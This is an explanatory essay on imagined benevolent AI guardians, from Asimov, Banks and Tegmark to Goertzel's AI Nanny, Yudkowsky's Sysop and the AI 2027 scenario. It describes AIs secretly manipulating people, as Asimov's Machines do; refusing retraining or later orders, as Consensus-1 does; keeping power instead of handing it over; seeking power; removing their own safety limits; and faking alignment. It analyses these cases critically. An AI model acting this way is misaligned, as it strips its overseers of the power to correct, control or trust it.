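# Benevolent AI guardians in imagined futures

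## What an AI guardian is and the forms it takes

In *Life 3.0* (2017), a book on the future of artificial intelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a "protector god" that looks after the world. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes it as an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI that works for human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that let people keep feeling in control of their destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

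An AI guardian is an AI system, or a group of them, with the power and the task of stopping catastrophic threats to a whole civilisation. The protector god is one example. Tegmark's twelve imagined futures also include AIs that are not guardians because they lack the task. His "conquerors" have enough power but use it to get rid of humanity, and humans confine his "enslaved god" and use it however they like, for good or bad. A virus scanner has a protective task but far too little power to be a guardian. Nobody has built an AI guardian, but they appear in novels and films, in philosophical papers, and in the long month-by-month scenarios that some forecasters now write.

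### Why hopeful futures need one

Most hopeful stories about advanced AI reach a point where things have gone well, but the technology that got people there is still around. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published in 2025, illustrates this in the more hopeful of its two endings. *Our first project*, the nonprofit's announcement of the scenario, calls this ending "utopia (sort of)". In it, an AI called Safer-3 is asked for the most dangerous thing it could do, and it offers plans for a mirror-life organism (one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life) that would probably destroy the biosphere. The story then moves on to fusion power, flying cars and the settlement of the solar system, but the plans still exist, so something has to keep people and machines from using them.

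The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the general argument much earlier, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He starts from three claims about technology: nobody can practically stop its advance, ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage with it, and humans will fall further behind in monitoring it. He asks readers to picture a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists, first using the tools of 2011 and then those of a couple of decades later. Goertzel grants that none of these claims is certain. The third looks the weakest, since it rests mostly on how slow government regulators have been so far.

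A second reason, which doesn't depend on anybody being disaffected, is the difficulty of coordination. In an arms race, for example, every side would be better off if all of them stopped, but none dares to stop first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve some problems of this kind. A guardian strong enough to hold every side to the same rule could solve them.

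Humans might prevent superintelligence themselves, as they do in two of Tegmark's futures. In one, an Orwellian state bans certain kinds of AI research and watches everybody, and in the other, people go back to living roughly as the Amish do. Few people would choose either future, which is probably a good part of the appeal of giving the job to a machine.

### Misaligned AI and stolen AI

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Most imagined guardians are superintelligent, but a guardian doesn't have to be. Goertzel wants his to be only "somewhat above the human level," though he explains this as being as far above humans as humans are above apes.

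An AI is aligned if it has the goals and principles its makers meant it to have, and misaligned otherwise. A company can write its principles down and train a model on them, but the AI Futures Project explains that the company has no way to check afterwards that the training worked. Good behaviour doesn't show that a model is aligned, because a model that follows the principles for now, as a means to some other end, can behave just like one that holds them.

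The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, the leading American model, using an insider's credentials. The thieves take 4 per cent of the file from each of 25 servers, about 2.5 terabytes in all, in under two hours.

A stolen AI is an AI that people not entitled to it have copied or seized. The AI itself may have nothing wrong with it. Agent-2, for example, may work for the thieves exactly as it worked for the company that trained it. Later in the same scenario, a Chinese company builds its own model, DeepCent-2, which is in its rightful owner's hands but has the wrong goals. It tells its American rival that it doesn't care about China at all and would sell out the population "for a song". Either model can become a rogue AI, one that acts outside the control of anyone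 entitled to direct it.

Misalignment and theft call for different remedies. Better training might have given DeepCent-2 the right goals, but it would not have stopped Agent-2's file from being stolen. The distinction is less clear when insiders are involved. The AI Futures Project also considers executives who secretly train their company's models to be loyal to them. Such a model does what those executives wanted, and whether they have in effect stolen it depends on who had the right to direct it.

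### Five choices

Five choices account for most of the differences between one imagined guardian and the next.

The most visible difference among AI guardians is whether there is one or many. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" is a single superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton, and a sufficiently powerful machine could be one. The best-known society of guardians is in the novels of Iain M. Banks. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes the Culture as a civilisation of humans and AIs spread across the galaxy. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and many of its habitats, and no one of them rules the rest. The Minds are not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though he allows that agents with the same basic values can add up to one. He rules out any world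 order that has independent civilisations within reach, and the Culture shares its galaxy with a few dozen major ones.

A guardian can work openly or in hiding. In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, everyone knows that an AI runs society, while in his "protector god" scenario the AI conceals itself. Bostrom describes something in between, a machine that enforces a few background conditions and is "virtually undetectable" in daily life, even though everyone could know it exists.

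Guardians also differ in how much they do. The gatekeeper interferes as little as its one task allows. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have worldwide surveillance and a massive force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies and also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Even a minimal task can have very large effects, since technological progress stops for ever under the gatekeeper.

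Some guardians are designed to be temporary. Goertzel's AI Nanny must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. The delay is meant to give humanity time to prepare for the Singularity, when AI grows far beyond human intelligence and remakes the world. Goertzel's later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. LessWrong's entry *Nanny AI* adds a third possibility, a guardian that stays until certain conditions are met, however long that takes.

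The last choice is whether the guardian answers to anyone. In the Culture, Banks explains, any citizen may propose a vote on any issue, and the machines usually carry out the result. At the other extreme, two rival superintelligences in *AI 2027* jointly design Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty between America and China. It puts the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. It isn't corrigible, the AI safety term for being open to correction, change or shutdown by those it serves.

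| Guardian | One or many | Open or hidden | Minimal or far-reaching | Temporary or permanent | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god (Tegmark) | One | Hidden | Far-reaching aims, light touch | No end date | No one |
| Benevolent dictator (Tegmark) | One | Open | Far-reaching | No end date | No one, though most people approve |
| Gatekeeper (Tegmark) | One | Not specified | Minimal | Permanent | No one |
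| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | One | Open | Far-reaching | Temporary, at most 200 years | Partly to the majority, whose opposition it must anticipate |
| The Culture's Minds (Banks) | Many | Open, with a covert branch | Far-reaching | No end date | Partly to citizens, by referendum |
| Consensus-1 (*AI 2027*) | One, with two designers | Known to exist, true terms hidden from China | Minimal on paper | Permanent | No one; the treaty outranks later orders |

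Of the six guardians, only Goertzel's AI Nanny has an end date. None is fully answerable to the people it protects. The two that come closest are the Culture's, whose citizens vote, and the AI Nanny, which has a strong inhibition against doing anything a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The AI Nanny has to predict what people would think, and nobody is required to ask them.

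The choices also depend on each other. A guardian that hides can hardly take instructions from people who doubt that it exists. A temporary guardian needs a successor, and Goertzel's hands over to an AI more powerful than itself, which only postpones the question of trust. A guardian can also be partly open. The Culture deals with other civilisations through a service called Contact, which has a covert operations branch called Special Circumstances. In *AI 2027*, everyone knows about the treaty that Consensus-1 enforces, but the Chinese leadership and the public know only a decoy version.

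### Two early guardians

The two main ancestors of the AI guardian date from the first years of the atomic age. Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in a magazine in June 1950 and in the book *I, Robot* later that year. It takes place in 2052, when four computers, the Machines, manage the economies of Earth's four regions. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, tours the regions because the Machines have begun to make small mistakes (Asimov, 1950). In the East, a man named Vrasayana has lost his iodine plant because the Machine let a more efficient competitor open in the same city without warning him. In the Tropics, an engineer named Villafranca has resigned from the Mexican Canal after a cave-in, protesting that the Machine had given him different figures the first time.

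Villafranca belongs to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and Byerley comes to suspect its members of sabotage by disobedience. He wants to suppress the Society, but Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him this won't work because the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. A rule forbids the Machines to harm a human being. They have stretched it to cover humanity as a whole, concluded that humanity needs them, and begun moving their opponents out of positions of influence. They do this gently. Vrasayana even gets a job at the new plant, though with less responsibility and less pay. Everyone knows the Machines exist, but they hide what they are doing from almost everyone, since people who knew might resist.

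Unlike the secretive Machines, the robots in Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, which opened in September 1951, operate openly. Klaatu, a visitor from space, tells a gathering of scientists that other planets have created robots to patrol in spaceships and act automatically against any aggressor. "In matters of aggression, we have given them absolute power over us," he says in the closing speech, as quoted on IMDb, adding that this power "cannot be revoked". Earth may join the arrangement and live in peace, but the robots will burn it to a cinder if it carries its violence into space.

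Julian Blaustein, the producer of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, wanted to promote a strong United Nations, and Klaatu compares the film's robots to policemen whom a society hires to enforce its laws. The comparison only partly holds, because a society can dismiss its policemen but the robots' power cannot be revoked.

### What a story can show

Stories like these are thought experiments, useful for exposing assumptions because the writer has to supply the steps between one event and the next. Banks concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with the people who made them, but he addresses this only in an aside, saying that the design of their software "may be amenable to optimization in this regard". Designing AIs this way is more or less the whole alignment problem, and everything good about the Culture depends on that problem having a solution.

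A story can also test whether an idea is consistent. In Asimov's plot, machines with a built-in rule against harming people still take control away from them. Because the plot is coherent, it shows that such a rule doesn't make this impossible, however unlikely the plot may be. It doesn't show that real machines would reason as his do.

The omissions in an imagined future can be as useful to study as its contents. Banks mentions that the Culture's formation was much more troubled than its later manner suggests, but he doesn't tell that history, which anyone hoping to build such a society would most want to read. In *AI 2040*, a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 through what Axios' *First look* (2026) described as a "verified slowdown". A reader commenting on the announcement objected that the plan seems to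 assume political leaders will already see AI as the safety community does by 2028, and that it omits the possibility of the American government simply taking over the AI companies.

A story can't show how likely its events are. Detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable, because every added step also has to happen. Ten independent steps that each have an 80 per cent chance will all happen only about one time in nine. Writers also choose how their stories end. The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2027* as a forecast and *AI 2040* as a recommendation, but even in the forecast it steered the second ending towards a good outcome, which it says made that ending harder to write. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a committee vote on whether to slow down, which goes 6–4 in favour in the hopeful ending. An AI called Consensus-1 then keeps a peace that lets people settle the solar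 system, while in the other ending it serves AIs that leave nothing of humanity but brain scans and genomes in a memory bank.

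## The case for one machine guardian, permanent or temporary

A single AI could stop all others only if nothing else could stop it. Bostrom includes this condition in his idea of a singleton, whose top-level agency has two powers. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. National governments already have something like this control over their territory, but supremacy is much rarer, since no government today can be sure that nobody will ever conquer or overthrow it.

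### What one power at the top could do

The case for a single machine guardian starts with problems that rivals can't solve among themselves, such as arms races, which Bostrom considers costly even when no war follows. Rival powers might also race to settle space and burn up resources that everyone could have shared. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts this will happen unless a singleton prevents it. Evolution is a slower danger, because the traits that spread fastest in a population aren't necessarily good and could eventually produce something terrible. A singleton could counter this by changing which traits are advantageous.

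Bostrom's remaining example is a state, group or person that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the wealth. This example fits his list awkwardly, because the winner might well become a singleton. He answers that a singleton people create beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one a winner creates afterwards.

A singleton does not have to be a machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and even a moral code whose followers favour one another until joining is in everybody's interest. A machine might govern less intrusively than people would. Large human bureaucracies tend to be rigid and unimaginative and to expand their own powers, but Bostrom thinks a singleton need not be like that. He imagines a nearly undetectable machine under which people could pursue aims as varied and conflicting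 as those of citizens in a liberal democracy.

Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. If so, people can only choose between a singleton that somebody has designed with care and one that the winner of a race imposes. This may be the best argument for a guardian, but it depends heavily on the forecast. Bostrom points to the growth of human organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international bodies. That trend has run for thousands of years without producing anything close to a world government, so it is fairly weak evidence. His stronger argument is that an agency far ahead in AI could use its lead to stop others from catching up. The main danger he describes is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

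The guardian should also act earlier against other AIs than against other threats. It can shut down a bioweapons laboratory after finding it, but a second AI as capable as the guardian might copy itself, hide, or fight back and win. Most designs for a single guardian therefore include a ban on rival superintelligences.

### Permanent guardians with broad aims

Tegmark's benevolent dictator enforces strict rules, but according to Conn's summary, most people think this is a good thing. *Life 3.0* explains how that could be. The dictator divides the world into sectors with different ways of life, including sectors for religious people, pleasure and the pursuit of knowledge, and people may move between them. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on hurting others and on building a rival superintelligence. The other rules are local, so people who disagree about how to live don't have to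 settle the argument. This partly answers the objection that a world ruler would force one way of life on everybody.

The protector god has no visible rules. To keep people feeling in control, it can help only where its help looks like luck or their own achievement. If every child with cancer recovered, people would start to wonder why, so it has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who couldn't act on every message they read without showing the Germans that they had broken the code.

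A guardian could stay hidden more easily if it dealt only with catastrophes, because these are rare and a foiled plot looks like an ordinary failure. An engineered virus might not spread, for example, or a rogue AI might crash on its first day. Secrecy would therefore lead to far fewer deaths with a guardian than with a benefactor, though it raises its own questions about consent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, described another permanent guardian in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The Sysop, short for system operator, is a superintelligent AI that serves as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky's glossary entry calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who remembers being there, describes an early talk in which he proposed the idea to five people.

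An operating system controls what the programs on a computer can do by granting or denying their requests for memory or access to files. Even a faulty or malicious program normally can't overwrite another program's memory. The Sysop would control physical things in the same way. In Yudkowsky's description, people could ask it for almost anything, even to become superintelligent, and it would agree unless the request broke the rules of citizenship. It would refuse to kill someone, to hand over more than a fair share of the solar system's resources, or to transfer a person's mind into a computer against their will.

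Police officers mostly arrive after a crime, whereas the Sysop would make an attempted murder fail. It can also give its inhabitants a freedom that other guardians can't. Presumably it can let them become superintelligent because, however intelligent they get, they still have to go through it to move anything.

Yudkowsky argued for building a friendly superintelligence partly because he thought a ban on AI would fail. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that "we" should give up the most dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity isn't united enough to act as a "we". Some countries might ban AI, he argued, but computers would keep getting more powerful, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide halt to computing should first try to get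 one for nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

### Who writes the rules

Within three years Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the Sysop's rules, though not about the need for a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

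Yudkowsky still liked the idea of living under background rules that worked more like laws of nature than legislation and were few enough for a person to learn them all. But he no longer thought that programmers should choose them. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong, and rules built into the foundations are hard to remove.

Yudkowsky was, by his own account, once a "protected memory" libertarian. He wanted to rule out even the slightest interference with a person without their consent, much as an operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory. He came to doubt this rule when he considered infants. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan for becoming a human adult. That plan comes from genes and parents, and a machine that served only the infant's own wishes might turn the infant into something very strange. Yudkowsky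 thought most people would rather interfere. He was left unsure of the libertarian rule, and he didn't want to settle the question for everyone by building his answer into a machine.

His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* extends the point to any "bag of things" that programmers happen to favour, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. This counts against the protector god as much as it does against the Sysop, because the god's goal is human happiness and somebody would have had to decide what that means.

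The first version of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal also requires much less agreement among people for the machine to prevent a narrow disaster than to steer them towards a particular future. If people's distant, wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can follow, he wouldn't have the machine fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but he might have it stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He was already revising the details as he published them, but the difference is still a reason to prefer guardians that only forbid things, and forbid very little.

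### Guardians with one rule

In Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), the Eschaton is a superintelligence that emerges from Earth's computer networks in the twenty-first century. It moves most of the human population to planets around other stars without asking them. Its only rule, which it imposes for its own benefit, is that humans must not tamper with its past. In the novel, a ship that can travel faster than light can also arrive before it left, so somebody could go back and prevent the Eschaton from ever existing.

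Otherwise the Eschaton mostly leaves people alone. In the main plot, an authoritarian state called the New Republic sends a war fleet to a colony that visitors from space have overrun, and plans a route through time so that the fleet arrives before it is too late. An engineer who secretly works for the Eschaton tampers with a ship's drive to spoil the plan. A United Nations arms inspector is also on board, because the Eschaton's reprisals are drastic and don't spare bystanders. Frightened humans therefore do much of the enforcement, since they would rather stop an offender themselves than wait for the Eschaton.

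This kind of protection works even if nobody gave the Eschaton good values, and anybody can work out what it will forbid and why. But it protects people only from dangers they share with it, and it has no reason of its own to prevent a plague, a tyranny or an ordinary war. A wish to survive also doesn't explain why it moved humanity to new planets when it could have got rid of everyone, so the plot depends on some other motive.

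Tegmark's gatekeeper has an equally narrow rule, a ban on a second superintelligence, but its makers choose the rule. In Conn's description, people in this future have many robot helpers slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people have merged with machines. Technological progress has permanently stopped, which is surprising for a guardian with such a small task. This is probably because many lines of research, in computing or brain science for example, could eventually lead to superintelligence, so a ban on the last step has to cover many earlier ones.

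The gatekeeper's small task also leaves gaps. It wouldn't stop somebody from releasing an engineered plague unless designing the plague required a superintelligence. Its makers could add a rule about plagues, then one about nuclear war, then more as other dangers came up. Each addition would be sensible, but enough of them would give the gatekeeper most of the powers of the benevolent dictator.

### The AI Nanny

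Goertzel accepts the long list of powers but puts a time limit on them. He calls his guardian a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. He describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses and doesn't much like the idea, but he compares the Nanny to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary. He argues that the Stone Age didn't need governments because there were few people and few dangerous tools. Technology later created both the need for governments and the means to govern, and he expects it to do the same for the Nanny.

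Goertzel's design gives the Nanny surveillance systems, robots, and connections to building controls, robot factories and self-driving cars. Goertzel answers the objection that the surveillance is too hard to build by saying that it is advancing quickly anyway for more ordinary reasons, and he recommends David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*. The book is an odd choice of support because Brin wants people to be able to watch those in power as well as be watched, and no component of Goertzel's design lets people watch the Nanny.

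Goertzel gives the Nanny seven explicit goals and a mechanism that picks whatever action it calculates will serve them best. Besides handing over control, working against disease, death and scarcity, and deferring to a strong majority, the Nanny must prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. It is strongly inhibited from changing its goals or quickly changing its own intelligence. It must also stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals.

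The Nanny differs from the Sysop mainly in its limits on self-change. Its fixed goals shouldn't drift, and its intelligence grows slowly, so its makers have a chance of understanding it. But it can't outgrow a challenger by improving itself. Goertzel isn't worried that somebody will secretly build a smarter machine, because he thinks the Nanny could watch human inventors as easily as we could watch a room full of chimpanzees. That is reasonable if the Nanny comes first. A commenter on his article thought that several groups would probably reach human-level AI at about the same time, that some of their machines would be warlike, and that the Nanny needn't be the strongest of them.

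Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had sketched a much cruder limit on self-change, an "improvements counter". If a self-improving AI normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, it would stop improving and call for help once 50,000 had piled up without a programmer's approval. If the count still reached 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. He thought every self-improving system should have something like this because it is easy to build, but he saw it as only a stopgap. An AI able to read its own code might mistake the counter for a bug and remove it. Past a certain point, a limit works only if the AI sees a reason for it. Goertzel's Nanny meets this condition in theory, because its limits are among its goals.

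Goertzel sees two conceivable ways to put the Nanny in charge. One party could install it without asking the others, or the most powerful governments could install it together, if they cooperated more closely than they did in 2011. He also considers whether the builders might add a secret override so that the Nanny obeys only them. He says they would have good reason not to, because others who suspected an override would probably capture and torture them for the password. This argument isn't very reassuring, since people could suspect an override whether or not there was one. His other suggestion, an open and international project, seems better.

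### Whether a Nanny is easier to make safe

Goertzel's argument depends on two premises besides his claims about dangerous technology. The first is a value judgement that permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable, which is why his Nanny has to be temporary. The second is that a Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that could safely remake the world. Otherwise, people might as well build the world-remaking AI directly.

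In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the claim that a Nanny AI would be easier to build than a "Friendly" AI. According to LessWrong, they object that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems involved in building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky uses "Friendly" AI to mean a superintelligence that remains good for humanity however much it improves itself.

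Goertzel had already answered a bolder critic, who told him that a Nanny would be even harder to build than a Friendly AI. He found this wholly implausible. He thought that keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself was a difficult philosophical and technical problem, and that nobody could be certain about a mind massively more intelligent than their own. He considered a Nanny "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project.

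Goertzel's answer also meets part of the later objection, because a Nanny that hardly changes itself doesn't need goals that survive radical change. But this helps less if Yudkowsky was right in 2004 about where the difficulty lies. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal stable in a self-modifying mind was relatively straightforward, at least in theory. The hard part was specifying any goal so that the AI wouldn't wipe out humanity in pursuing it. An AI that learns to make humans smile, for instance, might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The Nanny may not be clever enough to rebuild the solar system, but it needs a solution to that problem nearly as much as a Friendly AI does, because it controls the world's robots.

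The Nanny's list of goals has the same problem. The Nanny must anticipate what a strong majority would oppose, which is a modest version of what Yudkowsky's extrapolating machine does. It must also recognise good advice in order to notice that it has misunderstood its goals, and Goertzel admits that it could misunderstand this goal as well. He replies only "Oops" to one of the objections he lists, that somebody might spot a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

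Another of Goertzel's concessions matters more now than it did in 2011. He thought it wouldn't be too hard to turn an AI into a Nanny if its designers had written its goals explicitly, as in OpenCog, one of the systems he was considering. It might be a more serious problem if the AI closely copied the human brain and its designers had only a weak understanding of its inner workings. Today's leading models aren't copies of brains, but they are closer to that case, because developers have no sure way to check what goals training has produced. For a guardian built this way, Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger argument. Goertzel could still reply that he claimed only that he couldn't find a less odious realistic alternative, not that the Nanny was safe.

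### The day of the handover

Suppose a Nanny with good goals has ruled well for two centuries and must now give up control of the world, though nobody can force it to. Human office-holders leave partly because other people could remove them if they stayed, but a guardian that can defeat every threat to its supremacy will leave only if its goals lead it to.

Goertzel relies on the Nanny wanting to give up power. He says that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology and doesn't apply to intelligent systems in general, and that an AI pursuing certain goals has no reason to exchange them for selfish ones. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this argument is mainly evolutionary, so it applies to an AI competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But the argument can also be made without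 competition. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a Nanny that wants to abolish disease can do so better while it runs the world than after it has stopped.

So the Nanny might refuse to leave even if its goals hadn't changed. It has to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job, and a more intelligent AI about to take over the world is a clear example. It also has a strong inhibition against doing what a strong majority would oppose. After 200 years of abundance and hardly any disease, a strong majority might well oppose the handover. Many of them could be the same people who had agreed to the date, since the Nanny would have been working to abolish involuntary death. Both goals would conflict with the instruction to hand over, and Goertzel doesn't say how the Nanny should weigh one goal against another.

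The successor has to be more intelligent than the Nanny, but nothing on the list requires it to be good. A fixed date is also a poor guide to whether the world is ready. If the hard problems are still unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ending its rule. If somebody solves them after only 20 years, everyone has to wait another 180, which he thinks is bearable because life will be pleasant.

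Either the Nanny would decide on each extension, judging for itself whether the world still needed it, or people would decide, relying mostly on what they had learned from the Nanny about the dangers outside. Its rule could become permanent even if each extension were reasonable. Yudkowsky expected a similar arrangement to cause trouble from the AI's side. He thought programmers could ask a rapidly improving AI to wait while they caught up, but that probably no sound system of goals could justify waiting for ever, or a series of short waits that the AI came to see as loss of nerve.

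The handover would be safer if leaving followed from the guardian's main goal instead of being an exception to it. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal describes such a guardian, in which the machine acts on what people would want if they were wiser, while giving some weight to what they want now. As people become wiser, these two sets of wishes converge, until people's direct votes can decide what happens. He therefore saw no need to add an end date or a special clause. The machine would give humanity a "breathing space" to grow up. If it found that people's wiser selves wouldn't want such a machine, it would shut down or replace itself with something else.

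But the machine still does all the predicting. If it is wrong about what wiser people would want, it will probably be wrong about when they have become wise enough to vote. In case the scheme failed, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the machine became impossible to stop. Nobody has a similar veto when the guardian is due to return its powers. Returning them in stages could reveal a refusal early, but people would still have no way to overrule it.

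### One chance to get it right

A stricter version of the argument has appeared since Goertzel wrote. It begins with Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that at some level of technology civilisation is almost certain to destroy itself unless it takes unprecedented precautions. If even one such disaster is final, people can't learn by trial and error. Somebody would have to foresee every danger of this kind, prepare the defences, watch the whole world and act in time.

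According to the argument, humans can't do this, and neither could a police force of technologically enhanced humans, because the enhancements would probably arrive after the dangers. AI is advancing faster than biotechnology or nanotechnology, so an aligned superintelligence might be ready before the worst weapons are. To stay in charge, it would have to limit the intelligence of all other AIs and humans, though the limit could be very high. It would also need an international body with the authority to appoint it and give it instructions.

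The argument that a single failure could be final applies to the guardian as well as to plagues and weapons. The guardian is a dangerous technology that people get to launch only once, and if no risk of final disaster is acceptable, then neither is the risk that the guardian fails. Defenders of the argument have to fall back on a weaker claim, something like Goertzel's position that a guardian is dangerous but less so than going without one. That may be true, but nobody knows how to measure either risk.

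Yudkowsky has come to the opposite conclusion and calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, a kind of policy he thought impossible in 2001. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* traces his path from the Sysop to this position and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, similarly recommends against building it at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. A ban would spare everyone the risk of a faulty guardian, but humans would have to enforce it in every country for as long as it lasted. Goertzel doubted that they could. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed giving up only the most dangerous technologies, Goertzel replied that enforcing even this would probably require some form of AI Nanny.

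## The case for many guardians, as in Banks's Culture

If a single guardian goes wrong, nothing can stop it. The main reason for wanting several guardians of similar strength is that they could stop one another. The Culture is probably the fullest portrayal of such an arrangement. In nine novels and a few shorter pieces published between 1987 and 2012, Banks worked out how some thirty trillion people could live under the protection of superintelligent Minds that have no ruler.

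Banks's idea for the Culture started with a character rather than a question about AI. In an interview with Roberts (2014), he explained that he had needed an employer that would put Zakalwe, the mercenary hero of *Use of Weapons*, on the side of the good guys. He came up with a society that was broadly virtuous but willing to hire violent men for its dirty work, and his other ideas developed around it.

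### Why nobody rules

Banks attributes the Culture's lack of a ruler mostly to the nature of space. On a planet, a government can surround a rebellious town and wait for it to surrender. A ship or habitat in space has to be nearly self-sufficient, so its inhabitants can leave and live without the government. The government could still destroy it, but would then lose whatever it hoped to gain from keeping it, and Banks thinks that killing a hundred rebels usually produces two or three hundred more. To keep control, the rulers would have to win every such contest. The ships and habitats that founded the Culture broke away from nation states and companies in this way about nine thousand years before the stories. They stayed together because they needed one another's support.

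Banks admits that his history could most easily have gone differently at this point, since a government might have the means and the will to hold on. His argument also raises a problem, because if anybody can leave in a self-sufficient ship, so can somebody who wants to build a terrible weapon, and that person also has to succeed only once. A society like this needs a way to handle dangerous people without a central authority, both at home and after they leave.

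### Order without laws

At home the Culture relies on manners instead of laws. When people behave badly, others stop speaking to them, stop inviting them to parties, and publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. Nobody is short of anything, so there is little reason to steal. The worst crime is murder, which includes destroying an AI's whole personality. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a robot that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. There are milder versions for people who are violent but have not killed.

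In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh tells a foreigner that the slap-drone also ruins a murderer's social life. The critic Alan Jacobs quotes the exchange in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis. Gurgeh adds that it is hard to get away with anything when everybody has a terminal, the device that connects people to the local Mind. Citizens can tell a Mind to stop listening, and it seems to obey, at least for a while. The Minds could also read people's thoughts, but they regard doing so without permission as taboo, so manners restrain the Minds as well as the citizens.

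Yudkowsky's Sysop would prevent a person's first murder, whereas a slap-drone only stops a murderer from killing again. The Culture accepts occasional killings so that it doesn't have to supervise everyone else so closely. This tradeoff is reasonable for ordinary violence, but it would be a bad one for a weapon that can kill a whole population the first time somebody uses it. Banks doesn't say how the Culture's manners would deal with such a weapon.

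In the Culture's referendums, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected has one vote, whether human or machine. On an Orbital, a ring-shaped habitat that can hold billions of people, the controlling AI, known as the Hub, usually acts on the result. Humans take turns as liaison officers but have little executive power. One of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more somebody wants power, the less of it they should get. Megalomaniacs mostly end up playing elaborate games of conquest, usually in virtual reality.

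Keeping power from those who want it makes sense for human politicians but is hard to apply to the Minds. A Hub has far more power than any citizen, even if it has little desire for power, and citizens can't tell what a Mind wants. Other Minds may be better judges. A Hub is usually drawn from the well-regarded ship Minds, and Minds judge one another partly by how they treat the beings in their care. Voting counts for less on a ship, where the Mind and the vessel are effectively one person. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest, for example, a detour to watch a supernova.

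The biggest vote in the novels was on whether to fight the Idirans, a fanatically religious society expanding by conquest. The ships and habitats voted independently, and most chose war, which by Jacobs's account destroyed fifty-three planets and half a dozen stars. The minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Many of its members never came back, and its remnants still include millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Nobody forced the dissenters to take part in the war, and they kept Minds of their own to look after them. People who disagreed with a single guardian would have no other to turn to.

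All of this is simpler because the Culture's citizens are unusually easy to govern. Almost all of them carry genetic alterations, and they speak Marain, a language the Minds designed to shape how people think. Banks told Roberts that Marain was meant to be free of cultural bias but also contained encouragements to think rationally and even humanely, so it wasn't really neutral. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality has changed after he has spent a long time speaking a foreign language. Some readers find this sinister. Even on a friendlier reading, the Culture doesn't show that ordinary humans could do without laws.

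### Watching the people who leave

Some people find games a poor substitute for real power. They are free to have their own starship, though not one controlled by an AI, and fly it to some backward planet to set themselves up as God or Emperor. Contact is equally free to follow them and do whatever it thinks appropriate to stop them from harming anyone.

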